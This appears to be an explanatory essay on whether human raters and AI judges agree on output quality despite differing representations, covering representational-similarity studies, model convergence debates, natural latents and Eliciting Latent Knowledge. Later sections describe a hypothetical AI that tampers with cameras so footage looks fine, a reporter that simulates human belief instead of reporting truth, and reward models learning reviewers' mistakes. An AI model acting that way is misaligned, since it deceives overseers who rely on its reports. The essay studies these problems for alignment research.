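# Whether human raters and AI models come to agree on output quality when they represent the world differently

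## The question, and what agreement and representation mean

People rate the answers, summaries and programs that AI models produce, and developers rely on these ratings to compare models and train new ones. Other AI models now do some of this rating. A person and a model can give the same work the same rating while responding to quite different features of it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, therefore ask when such ratings come to match and how much a match matters.

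Suppose a clinic keeps each day's appointments as a single list in a database, and asks a coding model (a language model that writes software) to repair the function that adds a booking. The model submits a patch that reads the day's list, adds the booking at the end and writes the whole list back. Every visible test passes, because each test makes one booking at a time. A human reviewer reads the patch and approves it, and so does an LLM judge, a language model that developers use to rate the outputs of models. After the patch goes live, two receptionists press "save" in the same second. Both runs of the function read the same list of eleven appointments, and each adds its own booking. The second run to finish overwrites the list the first one saved, so the first booking disappears without an error message.

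Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. The clinic is invented, but similar faults occur in real systems. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes a program that looks for security holes by running several strategies in parallel. Some of those strategies wrote to the same output file, so the program sometimes submitted mismatched files. Faults like this are also hard to review. *DR.FIX* (2025) describes an automatic repair tool for data races, in which parts of a program access the same memory at once. Non-experts can take a long time to find the root cause of a race that experts consider simple. Developers approved 193 of the tool's 224 fixes, and their reasons for rejecting the others included that a fix was wrong even though it had passed the initial tests.

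### Outputs, verdicts and quality

The clinic's patch is an *output*, meaning what a model produces for a task. The two approvals are *verdicts*. A verdict can be a rating of one output or a choice between two. *Quality* is how well an output does what the task's owner would want with full information. The clinic's manager would not want this patch if told about the vanishing bookings, so its quality is low however many people approve it. A verdict is only an estimate of quality, because nobody can observe quality directly.

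The estimate can be rough even among experts. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and to merge it is to accept it.) The maintainers, who did not know who had written each patch, approved only about 68% of the human-written ones. Part of the shortfall may come from the setting, since they worked on old issues and without the projects' usual automatic checks.

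Verdicts also tend to be too favourable. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes that coding agents made to speed up software. Of the 30 accepted changes it measured, 18 delivered the improvement on the main workload, while 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse. The tests that came with the changes would not have helped a reviewer much, because in 17 of 28 cases they also passed on the old code.

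A passing test covers only the conditions in which it was run. Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026), in *Safe by Accident*, crashed LLM-written programs just before each write to a database or file, restarted them, and checked what remained. They did this under two settings of the same database library. The default automatically groups a series of writes, so that a crash undoes them all, while autocommit saves each write immediately. Of 1,092 working database programs that never left data half-updated under the default, 54% did under autocommit. One of the programs, a refund function, passes every functional test but pays the customer twice if the server goes down at the wrong moment. Some programs contained a construct that appears to protect a group of writes but has no such effect under autocommit, and Mahmud and colleagues think code reviewers are unlikely to notice. They studied crashes,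 whereas the clinic's problem is simultaneous users, but in both cases the code is readable, the tests pass, and the damage depends on a condition that the tests never vary.

### How verdicts train models

Developers also use verdicts on output quality to train models. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as one widely used method. In this method, people rate a system's outputs, and a separate model, called the *reward model*, learns from the ratings to score new outputs. Developers then adjust the original system to produce higher-scoring outputs. They can also write down what counts as good, have an LLM judge score the outputs, and use its verdicts as the reward.

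With either method, a model can be trained to repeat reviewers' mistakes. Suppose reviewers regularly prefer short patches like the clinic's to longer ones that lock the list while one user writes. A reward model that accurately predicts their preferences will give the short patches higher scores, and training will push the coding model towards writing more of them. The reward model works as intended, but its scores don't account for the lost bookings because no reviewer marked a patch down for them.

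### Representation and ontology

The word "representation" has different uses in different fields. *Use and usability* (2026) compares these uses, starting from a broad description of a representation as a state inside a biological or artificial agent that has content or stands in for something else. It may stand in for part of the environment, another internal state, or something that does not exist, such as a unicorn. In a neural network, the state is usually a pattern of activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. In a person, it might be a pattern of activity across many neurons. Researchers infer a representation from behaviour, for instance by checking which patches a reviewer treats as alike, or read it from a network's activations.

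The clinic's reviewer might encode the patch as three steps: fetch the list, add the booking, and save the list. A database specialist might encode the same lines as a read and a write, with a gap between them in which another write can occur. These are different *representations* of one output. A person's *ontology* is the stock of concepts from which they build their representations. The reviewer's ontology contains functions, lists and tests. The specialist's also contains locks and transactions, and the manager's may include patients, appointments and complaints. An LLM judge's ontology is harder to determine, because the phrase "race condition" in its review does not establish what its activations encode about the code.

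A verdict depends on more than the representation. Muttenthaler and colleagues break behaviour into a representation followed by a mapping from that representation to an output. For judge A and output *x*, this gives

v_A(x) = g_A(r_A(x)),

where r_A(x) is how judge A represents the output and g_A turns that representation into a verdict. If two judges differ in their verdicts, then they differ in r, in g, or in both. If their verdicts match, nothing follows about r. Two sorting programs can put a list in the same order by quite different steps, and two judges can reach "approve" in the same way.

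*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares small networks that draw the same picture of a skull by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. One such network captures the skull's left-right symmetry in its internal patterns. A network that learns the picture by the conventional training method usually ends up with two separate, tangled pathways for the two sides of the face. Because the pictures match, the difference shows only when someone inspects the internal patterns or disturbs the network's weights and watches what happens to the skull.

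Representation and verdict can therefore combine in four ways, all of them familiar from ordinary life:

| | Same verdict | Different verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar representation** | Two teachers follow a proof line by line, find the same missing step, and both fail it. | Two cooks taste a soup and both find it very salty; one serves it and the other pours it away. |
| **Different representation** | A sailor reads the sky, a forecaster reads a pressure chart, and both advise staying in harbour. | A buyer sees a bright, open room and wants the house; an engineer sees that a supporting wall has gone and advises against it. |

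Similarity of representation comes in degrees, so real cases will often fall between the rows. The clinic's patch belongs in the left-hand column, but its row is unknown because the two approvals would look the same in either row. The reviewer and the LLM judge may both have followed the story of one user saving one booking, or the reviewer may have followed it while the judge responded to tidy formatting and a list of passing tests.

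### Matching verdicts and correct verdicts

Three questions are easy to confuse here: whether the verdicts match, whether they match for the same reasons, and whether they are correct. For the clinic's patch, the verdicts match but are wrong. To find out whether the reasons match too, one could change a single feature of the patch, for example by making the variable names ugly, and see whose verdict changes. If the LLM judge now rejects the patch and the reviewer still approves it, they originally approved it for different reasons.

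*Verdict agreement* is how often two judges give the same verdict, whatever their reasons. High agreement may not mean the verdicts are more reliable, because the judges may share the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each give the right yes-or-no verdict on 80% of good patches and 80% of bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of patches (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and when they agree they are right about 94% of the time (0.64 ÷ 0.68). If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every patch but are right only 80% of the time, the same as either judge alone.

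The reasons for a judgment matter even to someone who cares only about correctness. If a human reviewer and an LLM judge both relied on the same passing tests, the second approval adds very little evidence to the first. It adds much more if they examined the patch in different ways and their mistakes are unrelated. Different representations could therefore be an advantage, provided they lead to different mistakes. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that similar representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for matching outputs, so making the two judges more alike internally would not guarantee that they agree.

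### Why the question arose in alignment theory

Training on approval requires a judge who can evaluate the output. The clinic could hire a database specialist, who would probably spot the fault. Alignment theorists worry about cases where the model has noticed the problem but no available person can evaluate the output.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. Its plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge each plan by the camera footage the system predicts. Some plans would tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake, and the footage would still look fine. The system must in some sense encode the tampering to predict the footage so well. People would withdraw their approval if they learned of the tampering. Extra cameras help until a plan defeats those as well. Training the system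 to answer questions about the diamond may also fail, because it may learn to give whatever answer a human observer would believe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, considers the core difficulty to be learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a variable observable for an agent if the agent has direct access to it when making a decision, and latent otherwise. Developers cannot give feedback that depends directly on variables that are latent for them. More data does not always solve this problem. In one of the paper's examples, a drone streams its camera picture and its LiDAR readings (distances measured by laser) to a human operator. The operator receives every reading but cannot interpret the LiDAR points, while the drone's AI may have much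 better guesses about the size and distance of nearby objects. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem does not show that such training usually fails.

How bad the problem is in practice depends on which concepts capable models learn. Some researchers expect such models to learn most human concepts anyway, because those concepts pick out real patterns in the world. The alignment researcher John Wentworth leans this way. His *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* uses "natural abstraction" for the idea that most human concepts translate faithfully, and at manageable length, into a strong AI's ontology. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects that ontology to be alien to us, at least in the places that matter. Wentworth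 gives Yudkowsky's side of this disagreement a 10–20% chance of being basically right. If Wentworth is right, a coding model that has detected the clinic's fault probably represents it as something close to "this booking will disappear", and the task is to get the model to report that to the reviewer. If Yudkowsky is right, there may be no translation short and reliable enough for any reviewer to use.

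## How far human and model representations differ, and whether this predicts their verdicts

Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about future AI systems, but researchers can already measure how closely existing networks' representations resemble people's. They do this by comparing which things a person and a network treat as alike. They cannot compare the representations directly, because a network encodes a photograph as hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can read a matching list out of a person's head.

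### Comparing two sets of similarities

The human data often come from an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Hebart and colleagues (2020) collected 1.46 million such choices from 5,301 online workers, using pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. Participants don't rate similarity on a scale, so differences in how they would use one don't affect the data.

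Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, applied the same task to vision networks. They fed in each picture, recorded the activations near the network's output end, and computed a cosine similarity for every pair of pictures:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

The cosine is 1 if two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The two pictures with the highest cosine are the closest pair, and the third is the odd one out. A network's score is the share of triplets where its odd one out matches the person's.

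An invented network has just two activations, one for redness and one for fruit. They are (4, 3) for a strawberry, (0, 1) for a banana and (1, 0) for a fire engine. A person rating how similar each pair of objects is might give the numbers in the second column.

| Pair | Person's rating (0–10) | Network's cosine | Cosine with the fruit activation doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry, banana | 8 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
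| Strawberry, fire engine | 3 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Banana, fire engine | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The person would pick the fire engine as the odd one out. In the network, the strawberry is closest to the fire engine, so the banana is the odd one out and the network gets this triplet wrong. Researchers can also correlate the person's column with the network's, a method called representational similarity analysis. The correlation here is 0.53, because both columns put the banana and the fire engine furthest apart. The network already encodes fruit but gives it too little weight. Doubling the fruit activation brings the strawberry closer to the banana, which makes the fire engine the odd one out and raises the correlation to 0.91.

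Real studies use far more items, and they also need an estimate of the highest score any predictor could reach, because people disagree with each other. Most people would pick the candelabra as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious odd one out. Hebart and colleagues gathered 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and estimated that no predictor could match more than about 67% of human choices, compared with a third for guessing.

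### What makes a network more human-like

In the 2022 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, a network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had almost no correlation with how well it matched people's odd-one-out choices (r = 0.099). The number of parameters had no visible relationship with this score either. Changing the training objective while keeping the architecture fixed changed the scores substantially, but changing the architecture while keeping the objective fixed hardly affected them. Networks also matched people more closely when they had learned from captioned pictures, or from larger and more varied photo collections.

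The researchers then used some of the human choices to learn a linear map, which reweights a network's activations, as doubling the fruit activation does in the example, and also mixes them. They tested the map on pictures it had not been fitted to. It substantially improved the match, both on these pictures and on two other datasets in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. The best networks reached 60–61.5%, against the ceiling of about 67%. Since a linear map cannot add information, much of what people use to compare objects must already have been in the networks.

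The map recovered concepts related to food and animals well, but those related to sports equipment and royal objects poorly. The networks trained on captioned images scored about the same even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so the researchers doubted that more data alone would close the remaining gap.

Language models allow a different approach, because they can do the odd-one-out task themselves. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compares 77 language models, each of which answered about 35,000 triplets. The researchers used each model's answers to map which concepts it treats as similar, then compared that map with the one from Hebart's participants. This method works even when a model's activations aren't public, but it means inferring the representation from behaviour, as researchers do with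 people.

Brain scans offer a third kind of evidence. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared language models with fMRI scans, which track activity across the brain. In most of these studies, researchers gave a person and a model the same material, fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the scan, and measured how well it predicted the person's brain activity. The reviewers conclude that larger and more capable models tend to predict brain activity better, but some of the results they report conflict with this. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions.

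Lin's result matters because larger models usually have more activations, which give a linear map more numbers to fit with. Part of their apparent resemblance to the brain may therefore come from the number of activations. The same problem affects comparisons between models.

### Whether capable models converge

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. If that were true and people's representations were near the same endpoint, the gap between human and model judges would shrink as models improved.

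The main evidence came from captioned photographs. A vision model encoded the photographs and a language model encoded the captions. For each item, researchers listed its ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. The overlap was larger for more capable language models. Researchers call this measure *local* because it depends only on which items are close together. A *global* measure compares the similarities between all pairs of items. The usual one is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 if the two patterns of similarity are identical except for scale.

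Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. If two models encode n items as unrelated lists of d random numbers, their expected CKA grows roughly in proportion to d/n. Wider models have a larger d, so they look more alike even when they share nothing. Depth causes a similar problem because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and a deeper model offers more chances of a high score by luck. Width affects neighbour overlap much less. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, the overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the models are.

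To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that each photograph was paired with the wrong caption, then repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and took the score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)),

where s is the original score. A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17, and any score below the threshold becomes zero.

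Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with vision models on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods.

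Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the calibration itself could have removed the global trend. The chance level of CKA differs between layers and is highest in those whose activations vary in the most independent directions. When researchers calibrate the best match over all layers, those layers largely set the threshold, even if the best real match occurs elsewhere. If the highest chance level in a model family grows faster with size than the best match does, the calibrated score can fall even though the raw similarity is rising.

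Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models, measuring each trend as the rank correlation between the score and model size. Calibration changed the CKA trend from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family and from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ. In the Pythia family, where the real score grew faster than the threshold, the trend only fell from 0.93 to 0.89. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

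Their results also depend heavily on technical choices. Huh and colleagues had clipped the activations before comparing them. When Shi and colleagues skipped that step and compared the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the trends in both CKA and neighbour overlap reversed, to −1.00 and −0.92. Two of the four families had only three model sizes, too few to establish a trend statistically.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the local/global contrast mixes up two differences, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. It joins all the items with the shortest possible set of links and counts the links that two models share. This overlap also grew with capability. When the lengths of the links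 had to match as well, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened. Shi and colleagues object that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeats the local one.

In Shi and colleagues' tests, a typical vision model and language model mostly placed different items closest together. With 256 captioned images, the two models shared about 9% of each item's ten nearest neighbours. With 16,384 images, they shared less than 1%. The overlap expected by chance falls even faster, from about 4% to 0.06%, so the models do have something in common.

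Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared how models encode common English words and found that the models agreed more on the more frequent ones. They suggest that a model encodes an object as the sum of its attributes, plus an error that shrinks as the model sees more examples of that object. If the same holds for code, models will differ most on unusual programs, which may also be where a reviewer needs the most help.

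None of these tests of convergence between vision and language models includes people. Models could become more like each other without becoming more like us, especially since they share training data and methods that people do not. Some of the evidence on model size suggests this is possible. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) found in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* that three Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters had about the same representational similarity to people.

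Even a close match between human and model representations would not settle what each system represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with an old problem in philosophy. If an internal state becomes active whenever a dog appears, but also when a horse appears in poor light, it might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light". Correlations alone cannot settle which, and Landau and Keren argue that we also need to know what the rest of the system uses the state for. For instance, two judges might both place the clinic's patch near other short patches, but one might use that grouping to assess readability and the other to look for missing locks.

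### From similar representations to similar verdicts

Similar representations might make similar verdicts more likely, but they do not guarantee them. The survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues cites a theory on a related question from *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023). The theory predicts a U-shaped relationship between how similar a model's representations are to people's and how well it does at few-shot learning, which means learning a new category from a handful of examples.

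The argument imagines two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice sees a new object and Bob has to work out where it belongs. Alice can only answer questions such as "is it closer to the cat or to the car?", and she answers according to her own representation. Let ε be the probability that Bob's representation would give the opposite answer. Information theory then says that each answer carries

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

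useful bits. If ε is 0.1, an answer carries about 0.53 bits, so Bob needs roughly two answers for every bit. If ε is 0.3, he needs more than eight. At 0.5 the answers are worthless to him. But at 0.9 he needs only two again, because he can learn to reverse everything Alice tells him.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the prediction on 491 vision networks, using more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. The networks learned new image categories from 1 to 80 examples each. Those with high or low similarity to people did better than those in between, even after the researchers corrected for ImageNet accuracy. The highly similar networks also performed better on misleading photographs and on sketches. The researchers conclude that similarity to people is often sufficient but not necessary for these benefits.

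The theory explains the upper end of the curve better than the lower end. Bob benefits from a large ε only if his representation is systematically the reverse of Alice's. If it is unrelated to hers, ε is 0.5 and he learns nothing. Few-shot learning also differs from evaluation, since the right label for a photograph does not depend on anyone's standards. If the result still carries over to training LLM judges, a judge that groups outputs as reviewers do could learn their standards from fewer examples.

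Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, looked at people's choices directly. In one experiment, 91 people chose which of two dinosaurs to give each picture to, using feedback to work out what each one liked, such as metal objects or food. In another, 82 people chose between two pictures for points. The researchers trained simple models on the activations of 86 networks, using the same pictures in the same order as people saw them, and checked how well these models predicted what people chose next.

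Networks predicted people's choices better if their representations were more similar to a concept map derived from human odd-one-out choices (ρ = 0.67). This is weaker evidence that similarity predicts behaviour than it seems, because the same map also determined the correct answers in both tasks. The tasks would be easier for a network close to the map, so it would tend to agree with people who had also learned the rule. Larger networks also predicted choices better (ρ = 0.48), contrary to what the 2022 study found for odd-one-out choices.

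In a more controlled comparison, Demircan and colleagues found the opposite. They used networks that other researchers had trained on the same pictures with different objectives. The networks trained on pictures alone were more similar to the human-derived map, but they predicted people's choices less well than the networks trained to match pictures with captions. Captions may carry extra information, so even this comparison wasn't perfectly fair. The researchers also tested three sets of networks that others had deliberately made more human-like, and found no consistent improvement in predicting choices.

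Few studies measure both representational similarity and verdicts on the same items. Bollepally and colleagues come closest. They asked 211 students and several language models to rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or concerning. To measure verdict agreement, they averaged the ratings within each type of sentence, such as idioms or slang, and correlated the human and model averages. To measure representational similarity, they treated each sentence's 40 ratings as its position in a space, measured the distances between sentences, and correlated the human and model distances.

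People and models generally agreed more closely on ratings than on distances. Llama, the weakest of the four main models, showed almost no correlation with people on the distances between sarcastic sentences (r = 0.007) in the first of two prompting conditions. GPT-4 did best, with correlations of roughly 0.60–0.90 on ratings and 0.50–0.85 on distances in that condition. The paper concludes that similar outputs may come from different representations of language.

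This inference warrants caution because averaging over many sentences hides disagreements about individual ones, so the ratings were bound to look somewhat more alike than the distances. The "representations" also consist of the same ratings, so the study doesn't measure the models' activations. Two random groups of students did agree closely on the distances, which suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation. But the paper reports that agreement as 0.95–1.00 in one place and 0.75–0.85 in another, and if the lower range is right, GPT-4 is not far behind people. Rating a sentence's sarcasm is also different from judging the quality of a summary or a patch.

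Similarity between representations can be expected to predict agreement only loosely, because a verdict can depend on a small part of a representation. Suppose two judges encode each patch as a hundred numbers and agree exactly on ninety-nine of them, covering its length, its style, the functions it calls and so on. The last number records whether a second user can write to the list before the first has finished. The two judges will find almost exactly the same patches alike, and they will score as very similar on any of the measures above. But if their verdicts depend on the last number, they will disagree about every patch for which that number differs between them, which could easily include the clinic's.

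A direct test would collect similarity judgments and verdicts from people on one set of outputs, and record the activations and verdicts of many LLM judges on the same outputs. Researchers would then check whether the judges with more human-like representations agreed more often with the human verdicts. They would have to compare judges of equal accuracy, because two judges who are usually right will usually agree, even if their representations differ.

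## How a model can match human verdicts without sharing human concepts

If people and models often represent outputs differently, a model needs some other way to reach the same verdicts. It could translate what it knows about an output into human concepts, then judge the output as a well-informed person would. Or it could skip the translation and predict what the person will say. The two methods give the same verdict when the person is right but differ when the person is wrong, as the clinic's reviewer was about the booking patch.

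### Two models of one world

Christiano and colleagues compare these methods by imagining that the AI and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The nets share variables for what the AI and the person can both observe, such as the video from the vault's camera, but their hidden variables can be completely different. The person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The AI might have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. Translating is easy in this case, because one can search the points for the diamond and then check which of the person's values covers that point.

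In symbols, let s be a state of the world as the person describes it and s′ a state as the AI describes it. Let P and P′ be the probabilities that each assigns to these states, and let ω be what both of them observe. A translation is a function c that turns the AI's states into the person's. An honest AI answers a question q by working out the likely states in its own terms, translating them, and reading off the answer:

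honest answer = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω))).

A person works in human terms from the start:

human answer = Answer(q, P(s | ω)).

For the clinic's patch, ω is the code together with a log of passing tests. Suppose the reviewer's model has only two states, "works" and "broken". He starts out 90% sure that the patch works, and thinks a broken patch would have a 10% chance of passing the tests. After seeing the log, he is about 99% sure (0.9 ÷ 0.91). The coding model's states are the possible orders in which reads and writes can happen. In its model, the tests would pass whether or not the patch can lose bookings, because no test saves two bookings at once. The log therefore doesn't change its estimate of whether the fault exists, and it still gives a high probability to orders in which one booking erases another, which translates to "broken" in the reviewer's model. Both expected the tests to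 pass, so the log gives neither any reason to doubt their own model.

### When a translation must exist

The function c might be hopelessly complicated, or it might not exist. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when one agent's concept must be a function of another's. A *latent* is a hidden variable that an agent uses to explain what it observes, such as the diamond's location or the bias of a coin. The theorem assumes that both agents make exactly the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but allows them to disagree about everything else.

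The theorem uses two conditions. *Mediation* means that the latent Λ accounts for everything that connects the two parts. Once you know Λ, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

*Redundancy* means that either part is enough to determine the latent:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent *natural* if it meets two conditions. It must be redundant, meaning that you can learn it from any of several parts of a system, and once you know it, parts that are far apart must tell you nothing more about each other. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant because any small patch of the frame reveals it. Their standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure it in any sizeable region, and once you know it, the exact positions of the molecules in one region tell you nothing about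 those in another region far away.

The theorem concerns a person's latent and an AI's latent that both satisfy mediation. The person's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the AI's, whichever mediating latent the AI uses, if and only if the person's latent is natural. The "if" part holds because the AI's latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common. If the person's latent can be read off either part, it is something the parts have in common, so the AI's latent must contain it. The "only if" part holds because the AI's latent could be a complete copy of X₁. This copy counts as a mediator, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more from seeing it again. A latent that can be read off every mediator must therefore be readable from X₁ alone, and by the same argument from X₂ alone.

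Suppose Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, each run will usually contain between 67% and 73% heads, so either run alone gives nearly the same estimate of the bias. This makes the bias approximately redundant across the two runs. It also mediates between them exactly, because anyone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second run from the first. An AI might never use the concept of bias and instead describe the coin by its shape and weight distribution. As long as its description accounts for the connection between the runs, one can recover a good estimate of the bias from it.

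Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a simpler concept, whether heads or tails came up more often in the first run. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, seeing only the second run leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the answer, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins so close to fair that the two runs might favour different sides. The theorem's error bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or 0 + 2 × 0.058, which is about 0.12 bits. So any latent that mediates between the two runs, however strange, almost determines which side came up more often in the first.

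The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. The translation could be very long, and Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Natural latents also don't exist for every pair of observables. The approximate version of the theorem relaxes the mediation and redundancy conditions, but it still assumes that the agents make the same predictions. People often want an AI because it predicts better than they do. If the coding model can predict when bookings will vanish and the reviewer can't, the theorem doesn't cover that part of the world, although it may cover many others.

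### Whether quality is a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss quality, so any answer about it is an inference from their conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be complete records of how the clinic's patch behaves in its first and second years. If the patch loses a booking every day, either record shows this, and "loses bookings" is redundant. Suppose instead that it loses one booking every two years on average. Any single year's record then has only about a 39% chance of showing a loss, so two people who read different years' records could easily disagree about the patch. Longer records would help, which is why Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into large chunks. A ten-year record would show at least one loss about 99% of the time, but the reviewer has to decide before the first year begins.

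Quality does worse on mediation, because a single grade can't account for everything that two years of records have in common, such as how busy the clinic is or when the receptionists take lunch. Quality is therefore not a natural latent by the strict definition. This may matter less than it seems, because Wentworth and Lorell also prove that redundancy alone makes a concept readable from any latent that mediates. A common fault should therefore be translatable even from a strange ontology, at least where the rater and the model make the same predictions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for rare faults.

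Quality also depends on what the owner wants. One manager might accept a lost booking every two years in exchange for faster software, another might not, and the patch's behaviour doesn't reveal which kind the clinic has. Adding the manager's reactions to both records would supply some of this information, but only about faults she notices. If she is happy with the patch in both years because she never hears about the lost booking, her approval is redundant across the records while the patch's quality is not. Approval may therefore meet the theorem's conditions more easily than quality, and training on such records could favour a model that represents what people approve of.

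### Predicting the verdict itself

Christiano and colleagues name the two ways of matching people's answers. A *direct translator* applies the function c to the information the AI holds and reports the result. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the observations and reports that. Developers could get either one when they train a *reporter*, a component that reads the AI's internal calculations and answers questions about them.

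The obvious way to train a reporter is to reward correct answers to questions that people can answer with confidence, but this can't separate the translator from the simulator. Developers could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and easy to see on camera, and reward the reporter for correctly answering "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", hoping that it will still answer honestly when a stronger AI takes over. A person's conclusion is always correct on these easy questions, so the translator and the simulator give the same answers and get the same rewards. When the stronger AI finds a plan that steals the diamond and leaves the video unchanged, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

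Human mistakes in the training data would make the problem worse, though Christiano and colleagues mostly set them aside. Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 patches and gets 50 of them wrong. A direct translator that judges every patch correctly matches 950 of his verdicts. A perfect simulator of the reviewer matches all 1,000, but it is wrong about the same 50 patches as he is. Training on his verdicts would favour the simulator, and so would choosing between two LLM judges by how often they agree with him.

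### Attempts to rule out the simulator

One proposed remedy is to take the labels from someone who knows more than the observer. In the report's version, a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching, then records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator uses number 9, but the observers think to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90, and conclude that everything is fine. A reporter that simulates the observers gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. For code, one programmer could hide a fault in a patch and supply the label, while another reviews the patch.

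However, a better simulator can also pass this test by predicting what an ideally thorough person would conclude after checking all 100 weaknesses. Those checks cover every attack a human operator could devise, so the simulator would answer every training question correctly. It would fail only on an attack that no person has the concepts to describe, such as one that corrupts the computer's memory through an unfamiliar physical effect in its transistors.

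AI assistants could teach the operator some of the missing concepts. But Christiano and colleagues point out that it may be much easier for a network to learn something in training than for people to understand it, even with help. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model might need far more compute to train. If the vault's AI learns faster than its assistants can explain, people will still be unable to understand some attacks.

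Another approach keeps the labels unchanged and penalises features that simulators are likely to have. A simulator must reproduce a person's reasoning to answer even one question, whereas a translator might look up something the AI has already worked out. Developers could therefore penalise reporters for using more computation.

This works only if the translator can look things up with little computation. If the AI's model of the vault contains 10 trillion variables, the diamond's location may be spread over a great many of them, and gathering it would take more computation. The computation needed to simulate a person doesn't grow with the size of the AI's model. If the training questions are easy enough for a person to reason through, the simulator could therefore need less computation than the translator, and the penalty would favour it. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample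 less discouraging than their earlier ones, because a training set with hard enough questions might give the translator a lasting advantage.

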